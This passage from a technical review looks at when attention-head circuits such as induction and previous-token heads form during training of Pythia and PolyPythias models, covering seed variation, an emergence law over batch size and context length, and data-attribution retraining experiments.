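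In the second explanation, these heads combine induction with other functions, and their induction scores fall because their attention is now divided. The paper's objection is that removing function-vector heads without significant induction scores still lowers few-shot accuracy. This objection is weaker than it seems because the experiment spared only the top 2% of induction heads. Function-vector heads typically rank just below that cut-off, so many of the removed heads may still perform some induction.

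Other research suggests that the heads may have generalised their original function. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which continue patterns of abstract variables instead of particular tokens, and finds that their outputs can be thought of as function vectors. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies models that learn from examples to add one to every sum. The heads responsible belong to a circuit structured like an induction circuit, but they pass on the operation "+1" where an induction head would copy a token. A head that shifted from matching tokens to matching roles would score lower on random tokens, which have no roles to match, but its place in the circuit would stay much the same. Both studies concern trained models, so they don't show that Pythia's heads develop this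 way.

A fixed 2% cut-off makes it harder to choose between these explanations, because a head can fall in rank while still performing induction. In Kapl and colleagues' grown model, L2·H10 kept a high induction score to the end of training but fell outside the top 2%, while three of its copies were inside.

Kapl and colleagues also confirm that function-vector heads emerge later than induction heads, but they do not report whether the function-vector heads had once performed induction. They trained each model with a single seed, and Yin and Steinhardt had one run per model size. The PolyPythias runs could be used to test for this change of function across seeds in models of up to 410 million parameters, where each run would provide about eight function-vector heads.

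## Ten training runs at each of five Pythia sizes

Van der Wal and colleagues released PolyPythias, a set of 45 new Pythia training runs, so that researchers could measure how much training results vary by chance. The new runs cover five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, bringing the total to ten runs at each size, and add nearly 7,000 checkpoints.

Van der Wal and colleagues compared the runs' answers to test questions, their internal representations and overall statistics of their weights, but did not examine attention heads. The evidence on heads in these runs comes from two other studies, one of previous-token heads and one of heads that help the model interpret ambiguous words.

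### What changes with the seed

All runs of a given size use the same code, settings and text collection. The seed changes the initial weights and what the researchers call "batch composition". They avoid the term "data order" because the training software shuffles the documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so runs with different seeds train on different sequences, not just the same ones in a different order. A document that fits into one sequence in one run may be split across two in another, changing which repetitions fall within the model's context.

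The appendix also lists six extra runs at 160 million parameters, three meant to change only the data and three meant to change only the initial weights. These runs could separate the two sources of variation, as Singh and colleagues did for the labelling task, but van der Wal and colleagues report no separate results for them.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the released checkpoints of the three weight-only runs vary neither the initial weights, despite the name, nor the data order. According to the paper, these runs differ from the original Pythia-160M because the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) kept a gradient from a first step that did depend on the seed. If so, they are close to repeats of the original with a small disturbance at the start. They could show how much a tiny difference grows during training, but not the effect of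 new initial weights. For its own experiments, the paper retrained Pythia-160M from new initial weights.

### Similar accuracy, different answers

Van der Wal and colleagues tested the models on eight benchmarks. Seven used multiple-choice questions, and one tested whether a model could predict the last word of a passage. On four of the eight, all the models did no better than guessing. On the other four, accuracy was similar across seeds at each model size, with two exceptions at 410 million parameters. Accuracy on these four improved most after step 1,000.

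Two models can have the same accuracy and still get different questions right. If each answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, they could share all 60 correct answers or only 20. To compare individual answers, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means two models give identical answers, and 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance. Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, and each model chooses every option equally often. They would agree on about 25 questions by chance. If they agree on 70, kappa is (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60.

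The researchers compared each new seed with the original run of the same size. Agreement peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by around step 10,000 and stayed there until the end of training. In the four-option example, these values correspond to about 78 and 63 matching answers out of 100. Few measurements cover the fall, because after step 1,000 the researchers tested only steps 3,000 and 13,000, then every 10,000 steps.

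The kappa between each run's answers and its own final answers rose to about 0.5 by step 1,000, stayed level until about step 10,000 and then rose again. At step 1,000, a model agreed more with other seeds at the same step than with its own finished version. At the end of training, seeds with nearly the same accuracy still gave noticeably different answers. Some of this disagreement probably comes from guessing on questions the models can't answer.

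The models' internal representations developed on a similar schedule. For seven language tasks, such as identifying parts of speech, the researchers trained a small classifier on each model's internal vectors to measure how much relevant information they held. The classifiers began to improve around step 1,000, and most levelled off by about step 10,000. Their performance curves had an average correlation of 0.99 across model sizes. The correlation is high partly because every curve rises and then levels off, so even curves that differ by a few thousand steps would be highly correlated.

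### Why agreement peaks early

Agreement between seeds peaks at step 1,000 and then falls. Induction heads also appear in Pythia at that step, but they may not cause the peak. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that it is an artefact of all the models first choosing the same wrong answers. A model that has learned only which words are common would prefer answers made of common words, and every seed learns nearly the same word frequencies. Kappa doesn't correct for this shared preference, because it adjusts only for how often each model chooses each option.

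Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, support this explanation with a more detailed measurement. They compared the full probability distributions that different seeds give for the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = Σ p(token) · log [p(token) / q(token)]

Here p and q are the probabilities from two runs, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. If there were only two tokens, and one run gave them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the other gave 0.5 to each, the divergence would be 0.19 nats. Identical distributions have a divergence of 0. The researchers averaged this over 4,662 tokens of held-out text for five seeds at each PolyPythias size and found four phases:

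| Training steps | Similarity between seeds | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 16 | Almost unchanged | Close to uniform over all tokens |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | Approach overall word frequencies |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | Begin to use context |
| From 2,000 | Slowly rises again in the larger models | Use more distant context |

The loss keeps falling throughout, so during the third phase each seed becomes a better model of the text while the seeds become less alike. The first uses of context differ considerably between seeds, and induction heads form during this period.

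The similarity peaks at about step 256 by this measure, earlier than the peak in kappa. Kappa is based only on the chosen answers to test questions, while the divergence covers all the probabilities on ordinary text. Both peaks come while the models still make little use of context.

Fehlauer and colleagues note that the fourth phase starts when in-context learning scores increase, and suggest that induction heads may stabilise training. The only evidence for this is the timing, as they did not score any heads. Their checkpoints in this period are at steps 512, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. The learning rate also stops rising at about this time. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) gives the warm-up as 1,430 steps for the Pythia sizes it covers, and Fehlauer and colleagues list the warm-up as a possible source of artefacts.

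A more direct test would compare tokens that continue a repeated sequence with tokens that don't. If induction heads make the seeds more alike, similarity should recover mostly on the tokens that continue a repetition. Fehlauer and colleagues instead grouped tokens by frequency, part of speech and how well the finished model predicts them. The seeds' predictions ended up most alike on common words and function words. On rare tokens, they were less alike at the end of training than at initialisation. Rare tokens include many names, which copying should help predict, but each frequency group mixes first mentions with repetitions, so this result doesn't show whether induction heads make the seeds more alike.

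In the last phase, runs of the larger models become more alike faster, while runs of the smallest end training about as far apart as they started. Agreement among seeds in the smallest models may therefore understate agreement in larger ones, at least in their predictions.

### Training maps

Van der Wal and colleagues also compared how the weights change, using a method called a training map. A training map divides a run into a few stages based on overall statistics of its weights. The researchers made the maps in three steps:

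1. For every checkpoint, they calculated 14 statistics, such as the average norm (overall size) of the weight matrices and the variance of the weights, and put them on a common scale.
2. For each model size, they fitted a hidden Markov model with five states to these statistics. A hidden Markov model assumes that each observation comes from one of a few unobserved states. It estimates the typical observations in each state and the probability of moving from one state to another. Such a model could, for example, divide a record of daily temperatures into seasons.
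3. They assigned each checkpoint to a state, which turned every run into a sequence of 154 states.

In most runs the sequence is simple, moving from state 0 through to state 4 without going back. The steps at which the moves occur are similar across seeds for the four smaller sizes. The table gives the averages and the spread across seeds, without the two outlier runs at 410M:

| Size | State 0 to 1 | State 1 to 2 | State 2 to 3 | State 3 to 4 |
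|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31M | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70M | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160M | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410M | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

The paper's text puts the first transition at around step 1,000 and the next two between steps 1,000 and 10,000, but the table puts the second and third well after step 10,000 at every size. The table seems more reliable, since another passage of the paper also places these two transitions in the later period.

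At 160M the spread is zero because all ten seeds made the first move at the same checkpoint, though each could have made it at any time between steps 1,000 and 2,000. At 410M the first move varies so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular run. 410M is the largest size with several public seeds, and it is the least consistent by this measure even without its two outliers. Van der Wal and colleagues leave the reason to future work. The outliers may have distorted the states, which were fitted to all ten runs.

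The maps provide little information about induction circuits. The statistics are averages over all of a model's weight matrices, so a few heads that change function would hardly affect them. Two runs with induction heads in different layers could have identical maps. The first transition also comes at step 2,000 or later on average, after induction heads have appeared in the original models.

### Two runs that went wrong

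The two exceptions are seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model. Van der Wal and colleagues found them by looking for runs whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean of the ten seeds at that size. They were the only runs that met this criterion and the only ones with sudden spikes in the training loss.

Their training maps also differ from those of the stable runs. Both runs enter state 2 early and never make the usual move to state 3, in which the norm and variance of the weights decrease. They jump to state 4 instead and later fall back to an earlier state as their performance drops sharply. The maps differ long before the accuracy does, but the researchers still needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final performance reliably.

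The full maps explained 99% of the variance in final accuracy among the 410M runs, and maps based on states learned from the 31M, 70M or 160M models did almost as well. But this result depends heavily on one run. The paper lists a "regression coefficient" for each run, but these appear to be predicted standardised accuracies, since the ten values add up to zero. The value is −2.80 for seed 4, −0.57 for seed 3, and between 0.29 and 0.49 for the other eight. Seed 4 alone accounts for about four fifths of the variance in these values, so a prediction that gets this run right will look very accurate.

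A researcher who compared circuits using seed 4 as the example of a 410M model would be studying an unstable run. Including such runs in statistics over all ten seeds would exaggerate the normal variation. Van der Wal and colleagues did not check whether the induction heads in these two runs survive the loss spikes.

The researchers note that step 1,000 is close to the 2.5 billion tokens at which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form, and to the start of the period in which Tigges and colleagues saw several kinds of head appear in Pythia. They take this as a sign that core functions emerge at a consistent stage whatever the size or seed. However, the heads were measured only in single runs, and the comparisons across seeds measured behaviour and weights. The researchers suggest that future work look for links between state transitions and circuit formation, but warn that the early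 transitions may be too consistent across seeds to reveal such links, in which case finding them would require intervening during training.

### Previous-token heads in 36 runs

Trott directly measured one part of the induction circuit. He used the nine new seeds at every size except 31M and gave each model sentences from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. At every checkpoint, he calculated each head's average attention to the preceding token and kept the highest value in the model.

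This maximum rose at a similar time in all 36 runs, generally around step 1,000. A smooth curve that depends only on the training step, not on model size or seed, explains 95% of the variance. On this curve, the onset falls between steps 512 and 2,000. In the 14M model, the timing also hardly depended on which story Trott used.

The fit is weaker evidence about timing than it looks in the figure, because most of the measurements come from before the rise or long after it, when the runs are likely to agree anyway. Trott used 16 checkpoints per run. Twelve cover the period from initialisation to step 1,000, and the last three are steps 50,000, 100,000 and 143,000. His list gives step 1,000 twice, and the second entry is probably a misprint for some later step.

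The fit depends little on exactly when each run rises. Suppose every run has a maximum of 0.2 up to step 512 and 0.8 at the four checkpoints after step 1,000. At step 1,000, half the runs have risen to 0.8, while the other half are still at 0.2 and rise one checkpoint later. A curve through the averages would still explain 92% of the variance. The correlations between runs, which averaged 0.99 within a size and 0.95 between sizes, are also insensitive to the exact timing. These results do rule out large differences, such as a seed that forms its previous-token heads ten times later than the others.

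Larger models had a slightly earlier onset, a steeper rise and a higher peak, and each trend was statistically significant. If Trott's logarithms are to base 10, his estimates imply that the 410M model's onset comes after about half as many steps as the 14M model's, and that its peak is about 0.10 higher. This early in training, the difference in onset is about one checkpoint, which is small enough to fit Tigges and colleagues' finding that, above a certain size, larger models do not form the necessary heads any earlier.

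Part of the trend may also come from the way Trott measured it. The 410M model has 384 heads and the 14M model has 24, and the highest of 384 values will tend to exceed the highest of 24 even if the heads are alike. Trott defines onset as the first step at which the maximum rises faster than a threshold, and averages that step over a range of thresholds. If two models begin to change at the same moment, the one with the steeper rise can pass the higher thresholds sooner and get an earlier onset, so the three trends are not independent. Pythia's larger models also use a lower peak learning rate, as *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* notes, so the models differ in more than size.

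Even so, model size seems to affect these curves more than the seed does. Trott compared the distance between the average curves of different sizes with the spread of each size's seeds around their average. The ratio of distance to spread was 11.4 for the 14M model, 3.4 for 70M, 2.4 for 160M and 4.0 for 410M.

Trott's main curves follow only the strongest head at each checkpoint, so, like those of Tigges and colleagues, they can fail to show when one head replaces another. He plotted individual heads over training only for layers 3 and 4 of the nine 14M runs, where the heads emerge at similar checkpoints.

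### Where the previous-token heads form

The layer in which these heads formed varied more. In the six-layer 14M model, the strongest previous-token heads tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, counting from 1. Across the four sizes, Trott found only some evidence that attention to the preceding token peaked in the middle layers. On average, this attention was lower in later layers.

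He concludes that the timing of previous-token heads is systematic but their position is not. For the 14M model this is a little too strong, because position is less predictable than timing but still far from random. If each seed's strongest head were equally likely to form in any of the six layers, only about a third of the seeds would have it in layer 3 or 4.

The result on position also depends more on the measure than the result on timing does. When Trott divided a head's attention to the preceding token by its attention to the current token, the timing results stayed the same but the position results changed.

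An induction head must be in a later layer than the previous-token head it relies on. In a six-layer model, a previous-token head in layer 4 can support induction heads only in layers 5 and 6, while one in layer 3 can also support an induction head in layer 4. The layer of the strongest previous-token head therefore limits where induction heads can form only if the circuit uses that head rather than a weaker one in an earlier layer. Trott measured attention without ablating any heads, so he cannot tell which previous-token heads the circuit uses.

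### Disambiguation heads in nine small models

A similar split appears in *Start Making Sense(s)*, a study of ambiguous words by Rivière and Trott (2025). For example, "lamb" means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". The researchers looked for heads that attend from the ambiguous noun to the word that determines its meaning. They also measured how well the distance between a model's internal vectors for the two uses predicts people's ratings of how closely the meanings are related.

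The study covered all 154 checkpoints of the original 14M run and its nine new seeds. In every seed, the largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the model's ability to distinguish meanings changed sharply around the same checkpoints. The head that attended most to the disambiguating word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

This isn't fully independent of Trott's result. The disambiguating word always comes immediately before the noun in these sentences, so an ordinary previous-token head would score highly. In the original run, two heads, L3·H1 and L3·H2, attended strongly to "friendly" in "friendly lamb". When the researchers changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", L3·H1 still attended to "friendly", but L3·H2 mostly attended to "of". L3·H2 therefore behaves largely like a previous-token head, although it attended more to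 disambiguating words than to preceding words in general. The researchers compared the seeds using the original sentences, so the same previous-token heads may be responsible for the split between layers in both studies.

Unlike Trott's study, this one includes ablations, though only in the original runs. Rivière and Trott disabled the two heads' learned attention by setting their query and key matrices to zero. In the 14M model, this reduced performance more than disabling two other heads in layer 3 did, and the difference was about a fifth of normal performance. Disabling L3·H1 did more harm early in training, while disabling L3·H2 did more harm later. This shift, which the researchers call "passing the baton", resembles the changes that Tigges and colleagues saw in Pythia-160M and suggests that turnover also occurs in the smallest Pythia model. In the 410M model, ablating the selected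 heads had an effect about 30 times smaller, which the researchers attribute partly to the model's many heads having overlapping functions.

They incorrectly describe the seeds as sharing the same sequence of training batches and differing only in their initial weights. In PolyPythias the batches differ as well, so the variation between layers 3 and 4 could come from the initial weights, the data or both.

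### Induction scores across the seeds

No published study appears to have scored induction heads seed by seed in PolyPythias. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses all ten seeds at every size but studies the models' behaviour. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) and *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compare internal activations between seeds but don't identify the heads that perform induction. The comparison by Aoyama and colleagues is still the closest direct evidence on onset. They trained their own models and repeated six of their configurations with two more seeds.

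The missing measurement would take little computing power. Trott ran all his models on a laptop, and an induction score needs only a few passes through each model on repeated random tokens. The released checkpoints would be enough to count the induction heads in each seed, find their layers and follow each head from step 1,000 to the end of training. Ablations could then show whether seeds with a late previous-token head rely on a different one for induction. With ten seeds per size, researchers could also check whether a difference between 160M and 410M is larger than the variation between seeds of the same size.

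The saved checkpoints are too far apart to date the onset precisely. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) had the same problem, so it used a small transformer trained from scratch and saved much more often. Training ten seeds of a 14M model from scratch and saving them as often would show how far apart their onsets are.

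## What sets the time at which induction heads appear

Every Pythia and PolyPythias run, whatever its model size or seed, uses a batch of 1,024 sequences and a context of 2,048 tokens. These shared settings could be why induction heads appear at a common point in training, but comparing runs within the suites can't test that. Aoyama and colleagues therefore trained new models, varying one setting at a time.

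Most of the models are two-layer versions of GPT-2 with 50 million parameters. Others have 12 layers and 125 million parameters, or 24 layers and 350 million. In the main experiments, every model trained on the same billion tokens of English web text from the CC-100 collection, with the same peak learning rate. One series varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences with a fixed context length of 1,024 tokens, and the other varied the context length from 4 to 2,048 tokens with a fixed batch size of 16.

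### Locating the onset

For each run, Aoyama and colleagues plotted the highest induction score of any head at each of 30 checkpoints. They fitted three connected straight segments to this curve, for the flat start, the steep rise and the plateau. They took the bend between the flat start and the rise as the onset.

This method needs no threshold, but it puts the onset earlier than a threshold does. Suppose a score stays at 0.02 until step 1,000 and then rises by 0.1 every 100 steps. The fit puts the onset at step 1,000, while a threshold of 0.3 puts it at step 1,280. The fit also has to interpolate between checkpoints, which are 10 million tokens apart up to 100 million tokens and 100 million apart after that.

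### The emergence law

The researchers summarise the onsets in one equation:

U = e^α · B^β · C^γ

U is the number of updates (training steps) before the onset, B is the number of sequences in a batch, and C is the context length in tokens. The constants come from a linear regression on the logarithms, using 35 models, six of which were Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Symbol | Role | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
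|---|---|---|---|
| α | Overall scale | 13.26 | 12.38 to 14.14 |
| β | Exponent of batch size | −0.37 | −0.45 to −0.29 |
| γ | Exponent of context length | −0.62 | −0.76 to −0.47 |

Both exponents are negative, so larger batches and longer contexts bring the onset forward when time is counted in updates. Each update processes B · C tokens, which gives the onset in tokens:

N = U · B · C = e^α · B^0.63 · C^0.38

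Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates before induction heads appear by about 23% but increases the number of tokens by about 55%. Doubling the context length reduces the updates by about 35% and increases the tokens by about 30%. Whether one model forms its induction heads earlier than another can therefore depend on whether time is measured in updates or tokens.

Contexts of 4, 8 and 16 tokens produced no induction heads at all, and the regression leaves those models out.

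When Aoyama and colleagues added model size to the equation, the exponent on size was −0.003, with a confidence interval of −0.130 to 0.125. They conclude that the onset does not depend on size, but the interval is wide enough to allow a moderate effect. A model a hundred times larger, about the difference between Pythia-70M and Pythia-6.9B, could need 0.55 to 1.8 times as many updates.

The predicted and observed onsets, in tokens, have a correlation of 0.986. This somewhat overstates the equation's accuracy, because both quantities contain the product B · C, which varies enormously between models. A stricter test fits the equation to 80% of the models and predicts the number of updates for the rest. Over five repeats with different models held out, the equation explained 77% to 93% of the variance.

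### Three seeds in six configurations

The table gives the onsets for the six configurations that the researchers repeated with two more seeds, probably all with the two-layer model. It converts their averages from what appear to be base-10 logarithms:

| Batch | Context | Mean onset (updates) | Mean onset (millions of tokens) | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 21 | 15% |
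| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 28 | 16% |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 53 | 7% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 94 | 2% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 127 | 5% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 426 | 8% |

The training settings affect when induction heads appear far more than the seed does, since the configurations differ by a factor of 25. Aoyama and colleagues describe the 95% confidence intervals as tight, but the interval for the shortest context is not especially tight. With only three seeds, a conventional interval for the mean extends about 2.5 standard deviations in each direction, which gives roughly 14,000 to 29,000 updates for the shortest context and 2,700 to 3,000 for the longest.

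If onset times vary by a similar 5–8% across Pythia's seeds, they differ by only a few dozen steps, and most seeds would have the same recorded onset in the released checkpoints.

### Applying the law to Pythia

With B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, the law gives an onset at about 410 updates, or 0.86 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues observed the onset near 2 billion tokens in most Pythia models.

Part of this gap comes from the measurements. The law gives the time when the rise starts, while Tigges and colleagues' curves show heads that already contribute to a task. If the scores began to rise at step 410, they could still be low at the step 512 checkpoint, and the first clear change would then appear at the step 1,000 checkpoint (2.1 billion tokens).

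The law probably also predicts too early an onset for large batches. In the runs with three seeds, raising the batch from 128 to 512 reduced the number of updates by 16%, whereas the law implies 40%. Doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 reduced it by 11%, whereas the law implies 35%. Extending these weaker effects to Pythia's settings gives about 660 updates, or 1.4 billion tokens. If the longer context had no effect, the estimate would be about 740 updates. Both estimates fall between the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000, so they fit the observed onset well. They are rough because they come from a few small models trained on different text.

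Aoyama and colleagues recognise this flattening and suggest that the law may apply only until larger batches and longer contexts stop helping. A longer context also makes the earlier occurrence of a token harder to find, which could eventually delay the onset.

The six Pythia models were part of the fit, so they can't serve as an independent test. Two sets of models from earlier studies can, at least roughly:

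| Models | Batch | Context | Onset from the law (billions of tokens) | Observed formation (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (part of the fit) | 1,024 | 2,048 | 0.86 | Near 2 |
| Olsson and colleagues, small models | About 128 | 8,192 | 0.39 | 1 to 3 |
| Hoogland and colleagues, two-layer model | 100 | 1,024 | 0.15 | 0.9 to 1.7 |

In both independent cases, the law predicts that induction heads appear earlier than they did. For the two-layer model, the predicted time is too early by a factor of nearly six, even when compared with the start of the observed period. Differences in measurement are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

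The learning rate may explain some of the discrepancy. The law has no term for the learning rate, and all the new models used the same peak value and a warm-up of only 1% of training, about 10 million tokens. In the six configurations with three seeds, the heads began to form after warm-up. Pythia's warm-up lasts 1,430 steps, and that of Olsson and colleagues' small models lasts 1.5 billion tokens, so in both cases the heads form while the updates are still relatively small. Hoogland and colleagues' model, with about 3 million parameters, is also far smaller than any in the fit. The law therefore seems reliable for comparing batch sizes and context lengths within one training set-up, but much less reliable for predicting when the heads will form in another.

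### Why the sizes agree

Pythia models of all sizes form induction heads at similar times partly because they share the two settings in the law. According to the law, a Pythia model trained with a batch size of 16 would reach the onset after about a fourteenth as many tokens. If a suite used larger batches for its larger models, those models would have later onsets, measured in tokens, even if size itself had no effect.

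In the new models, as in Pythia, model size had no detectable effect on when induction heads formed at a given batch size and context length. Size could have mattered despite the shared training settings, so the agreement across sizes isn't only a product of those settings. The figure of 2 billion tokens doesn't generalise, because induction heads began to form after 21 million tokens in one configuration and 426 million in another, on the same text.

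### How often and how reliably pairs repeat

A longer context adds tokens to each update and gives pairs of tokens more room to repeat. To separate these effects, Aoyama and colleagues kept the context at 64 tokens and selected passages to control what share contained a repeated pair. More repetition made the induction score rise faster and end higher. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

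They conclude that repetition doesn't change when induction heads appear, but their data leave some doubt. The correlation between repetition and onset time was −0.64 (p = 0.12), which is consistent with a real but moderate effect that they had too few models to confirm.

In a further experiment, the researchers distinguished two properties of a text. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran", three of the nine words are repeats ("the" twice and "cat" once), so the frequency is 0.33. Of these three, only the last "the" is followed by a word that followed it earlier, so the reliability is also 0.33.

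One study trained 60 models on artificial text generated from the pair statistics of CC-100, with different combinations of frequency and reliability imposed on the second half of each sequence. Reliability mattered more than frequency. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 but not with the values swapped, although both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs. This makes sense because a head that copies the earlier continuation is wrong 90% of the time in the second text.

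The fitted boundary between success and failure is:

reliability = 0.156 · frequency^(−0.378)

At a frequency of 0.5, the boundary is at a reliability of about 0.20, but it doesn't carry over directly to ordinary text. With a context of 1,024 tokens, CC-100 has an average frequency of 0.46 and a reliability of 0.14, which is below the boundary, yet models trained on it do form induction heads. A likely reason is that repetition is uniform in the artificial text but uneven in natural text. A web collection contains lists and tables in which nearly every pair recurs, and a model can learn from those.

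Pythia's training text, the Pile, is much more repetitive than CC-100. At Pythia's context length and with GPT-2's tokenizer, the Pile has a frequency of 0.72 and a reliability of 0.56, compared with 0.53 and 0.17 for CC-100. The law comes mostly from models trained on CC-100, so we can't use it to tell how much this difference affects when induction heads appear in Pythia.

In fully synthetic text, even very high repetition produced no heads with a high induction score when the underlying process generated each token independently of the one before. Some heads in these models still copied the right token, and Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether these heads use another mechanism.

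### Removing and adding influential text

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested the role of the data in Pythia by retraining the 14M, 31M, 70M and 160M models. They kept the original settings, data order and seeds, but removed or duplicated the sequences that seemed to contribute most to an induction head.

To find these sequences, they used an influence function, which estimates how a model would change if one training example had slightly more weight:

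influence of z = −∇L(z)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇f

L(z) is the loss on training sequence z. The function f measures how strongly the head raises the logits of the correct tokens on repeated random text. Both gradients (∇) are taken over only that head's weights. H describes the curvature of the loss, which determines how far the weights move in each direction. A sequence scores highly if learning from it would move the head's weights towards better copying.

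For Pythia-14M, Chen and colleagues scored all 1,024,000 sequences from training steps 1,000 to 1,999 and selected the 100,000 with the highest scores. They then retrained the model, either ignoring the gradients from these sequences or inserting extra copies of them at step 900. Ignoring the gradients delayed or weakened the induction head, and adding copies made it form sooner. Removing or adding the same number of random sequences had little effect. The results were similar in the three larger models. In all four models, the heads' scores eventually reached comparable levels with or without the changes.

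The most influential sequences included XML, LaTeX, computer code and meaningless repeated strings. This agrees with Aoyama and colleagues' results on repetition, but simple repetition may not be the whole explanation, because extra text with matched repeated pairs and triples had a weaker effect than the selected sequences.

The researchers also generated synthetic text from patterns in the sequences selected for the 14M model, and added it to the training of all four sizes. The table gives the target head's induction score at the end of the period they studied:

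| Pythia model | Without synthetic text | With synthetic text |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31M | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70M | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160M | 0.508 | 0.558 |

The gain was about 0.05 at every model size. Text based on the 160M model's own influential sequences raised that model's score by only 0.013. The same kinds of text therefore seem to promote induction heads across these sizes, which may be another reason models trained on the same collection agree.

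In-context learning, measured as the drop in loss from early to late tokens, improved or worsened with the induction scores. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. They acknowledge that other factors could be involved, and highly repetitive text might well improve a model's use of context in more than one way.

### Does the order of the data matter?

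Experiments on the 14M model make it unlikely that a particular batch triggers the heads at the same moment in every Pythia size, although the shared data order would allow this. Influential sequences were spread evenly over training, and those from early, middle and late periods worked about equally well when inserted into the period of fastest growth.

The head also kept developing when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the sequences during the period they studied. That is similar to reducing the batch size from 1,024 to about 51, which, according to the law, would roughly triple the number of updates before the onset. The shared batch size, context length and mixture of text are therefore better explanations for the common timing than the shared data order.

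The stage at which a model sees repetitive text may still matter. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* reports an experiment in which giving extra weight to repeated patterns sped up the formation of induction heads much more when it began as the circuit started to form than when it came earlier. This is compatible with the result above, which concerns where in the data the sequences come from rather than how far the model has developed when it sees them.

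### What more frequent checkpoints reveal

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* finds the first sign of induction in Pythia's released checkpoints at step 128, 0.27 billion tokens into training, when tokens that continue a repeated pattern begin to influence one another more. The signal strengthens until about step 30,000. But Fehlauer and colleagues found that Pythia models are still mostly learning overall word frequencies at step 128, so the early signal may reflect simpler statistics that these tokens share.

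In a rerun of Pythia-14M with more frequent checkpoints, the influence of tokens in repeated patterns rose sharply while the model was learning the induction circuit. In their own run of the 14M model, Chen and colleagues found that the induction score rose steeply between steps 1,200 and 2,000, then fluctuated slightly. This entire rise falls between two consecutive public checkpoints, at steps 1,000 and 2,000.

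Chen and colleagues chose a period for each model that covers the formation of its target head. The end of that period depends on model size:

| Pythia model | End of period, previous-token head | End of period, induction head | Tokens at the end of the induction period (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | Step 1,200 | Step 2,000 | 4.2 |
| 31M | Step 1,100 | Step 1,200 | 2.5 |
| 70M | Step 900 | Step 1,000 | 2.1 |
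| 160M | Step 700 | Step 800 | 1.7 |

These are approximate limits for the analysis, not measured onsets. The 70M model's induction head had a score of only 0.30 by the end of its period, while the others had reached between 0.43 and 0.51. Still, the 160M model reached a higher score than the 14M model in 40% as many steps, with the same batch size, context length and data order.

This effect of size is larger than any in Aoyama and colleagues' confidence interval, but their smallest model has 50 million parameters. Size may matter much less above that level than below it, which would fit Tigges and colleagues' results on how quickly Pythia models learn tasks. But with only one run per size, the seed could account for some of the difference.

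The previous-token period also ends before the induction period at every size, by 100 steps in the three larger models. The two-step mechanism requires this order.

### Compensation between heads in Pythia-160M

Changing the data also affected heads other than the target. In the 14M model, no head's induction score changed by more than about 0.1, and most scores moved in the same direction. In the 160M model, one head's score fell by 0.26 and the head stopped performing induction, while other heads became stronger. Chen and colleagues describe this as compensation and suggest that larger models can redistribute a function among more heads.

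The original and altered runs start from the same initial weights, so a head with a given label starts out identical in both runs. A modest change in the training data can therefore alter which heads perform induction, even when the model still develops the ability. In the 160M model, a researcher who followed only the weakened head would overestimate the effect on induction overall.

The evidence for a difference between sizes is preliminary. The largest change among the 160M model's 144 heads would probably exceed the largest among the 14M model's 24 even if heads in both models were equally variable. The weakened head and the strengthened ones may also have changed independently. To test for compensation, researchers could repeat the retraining with several random sets of sequences removed and check whether other heads consistently strengthen when one loses its function.

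## Turnover of induction heads in three models of about one billion parameters

Induction heads can lose their function when researchers change the training data, as Chen and colleagues did, but also during a single undisturbed training run. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, a single-author preprint from June 2026, Xu measured how often this happens in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B.

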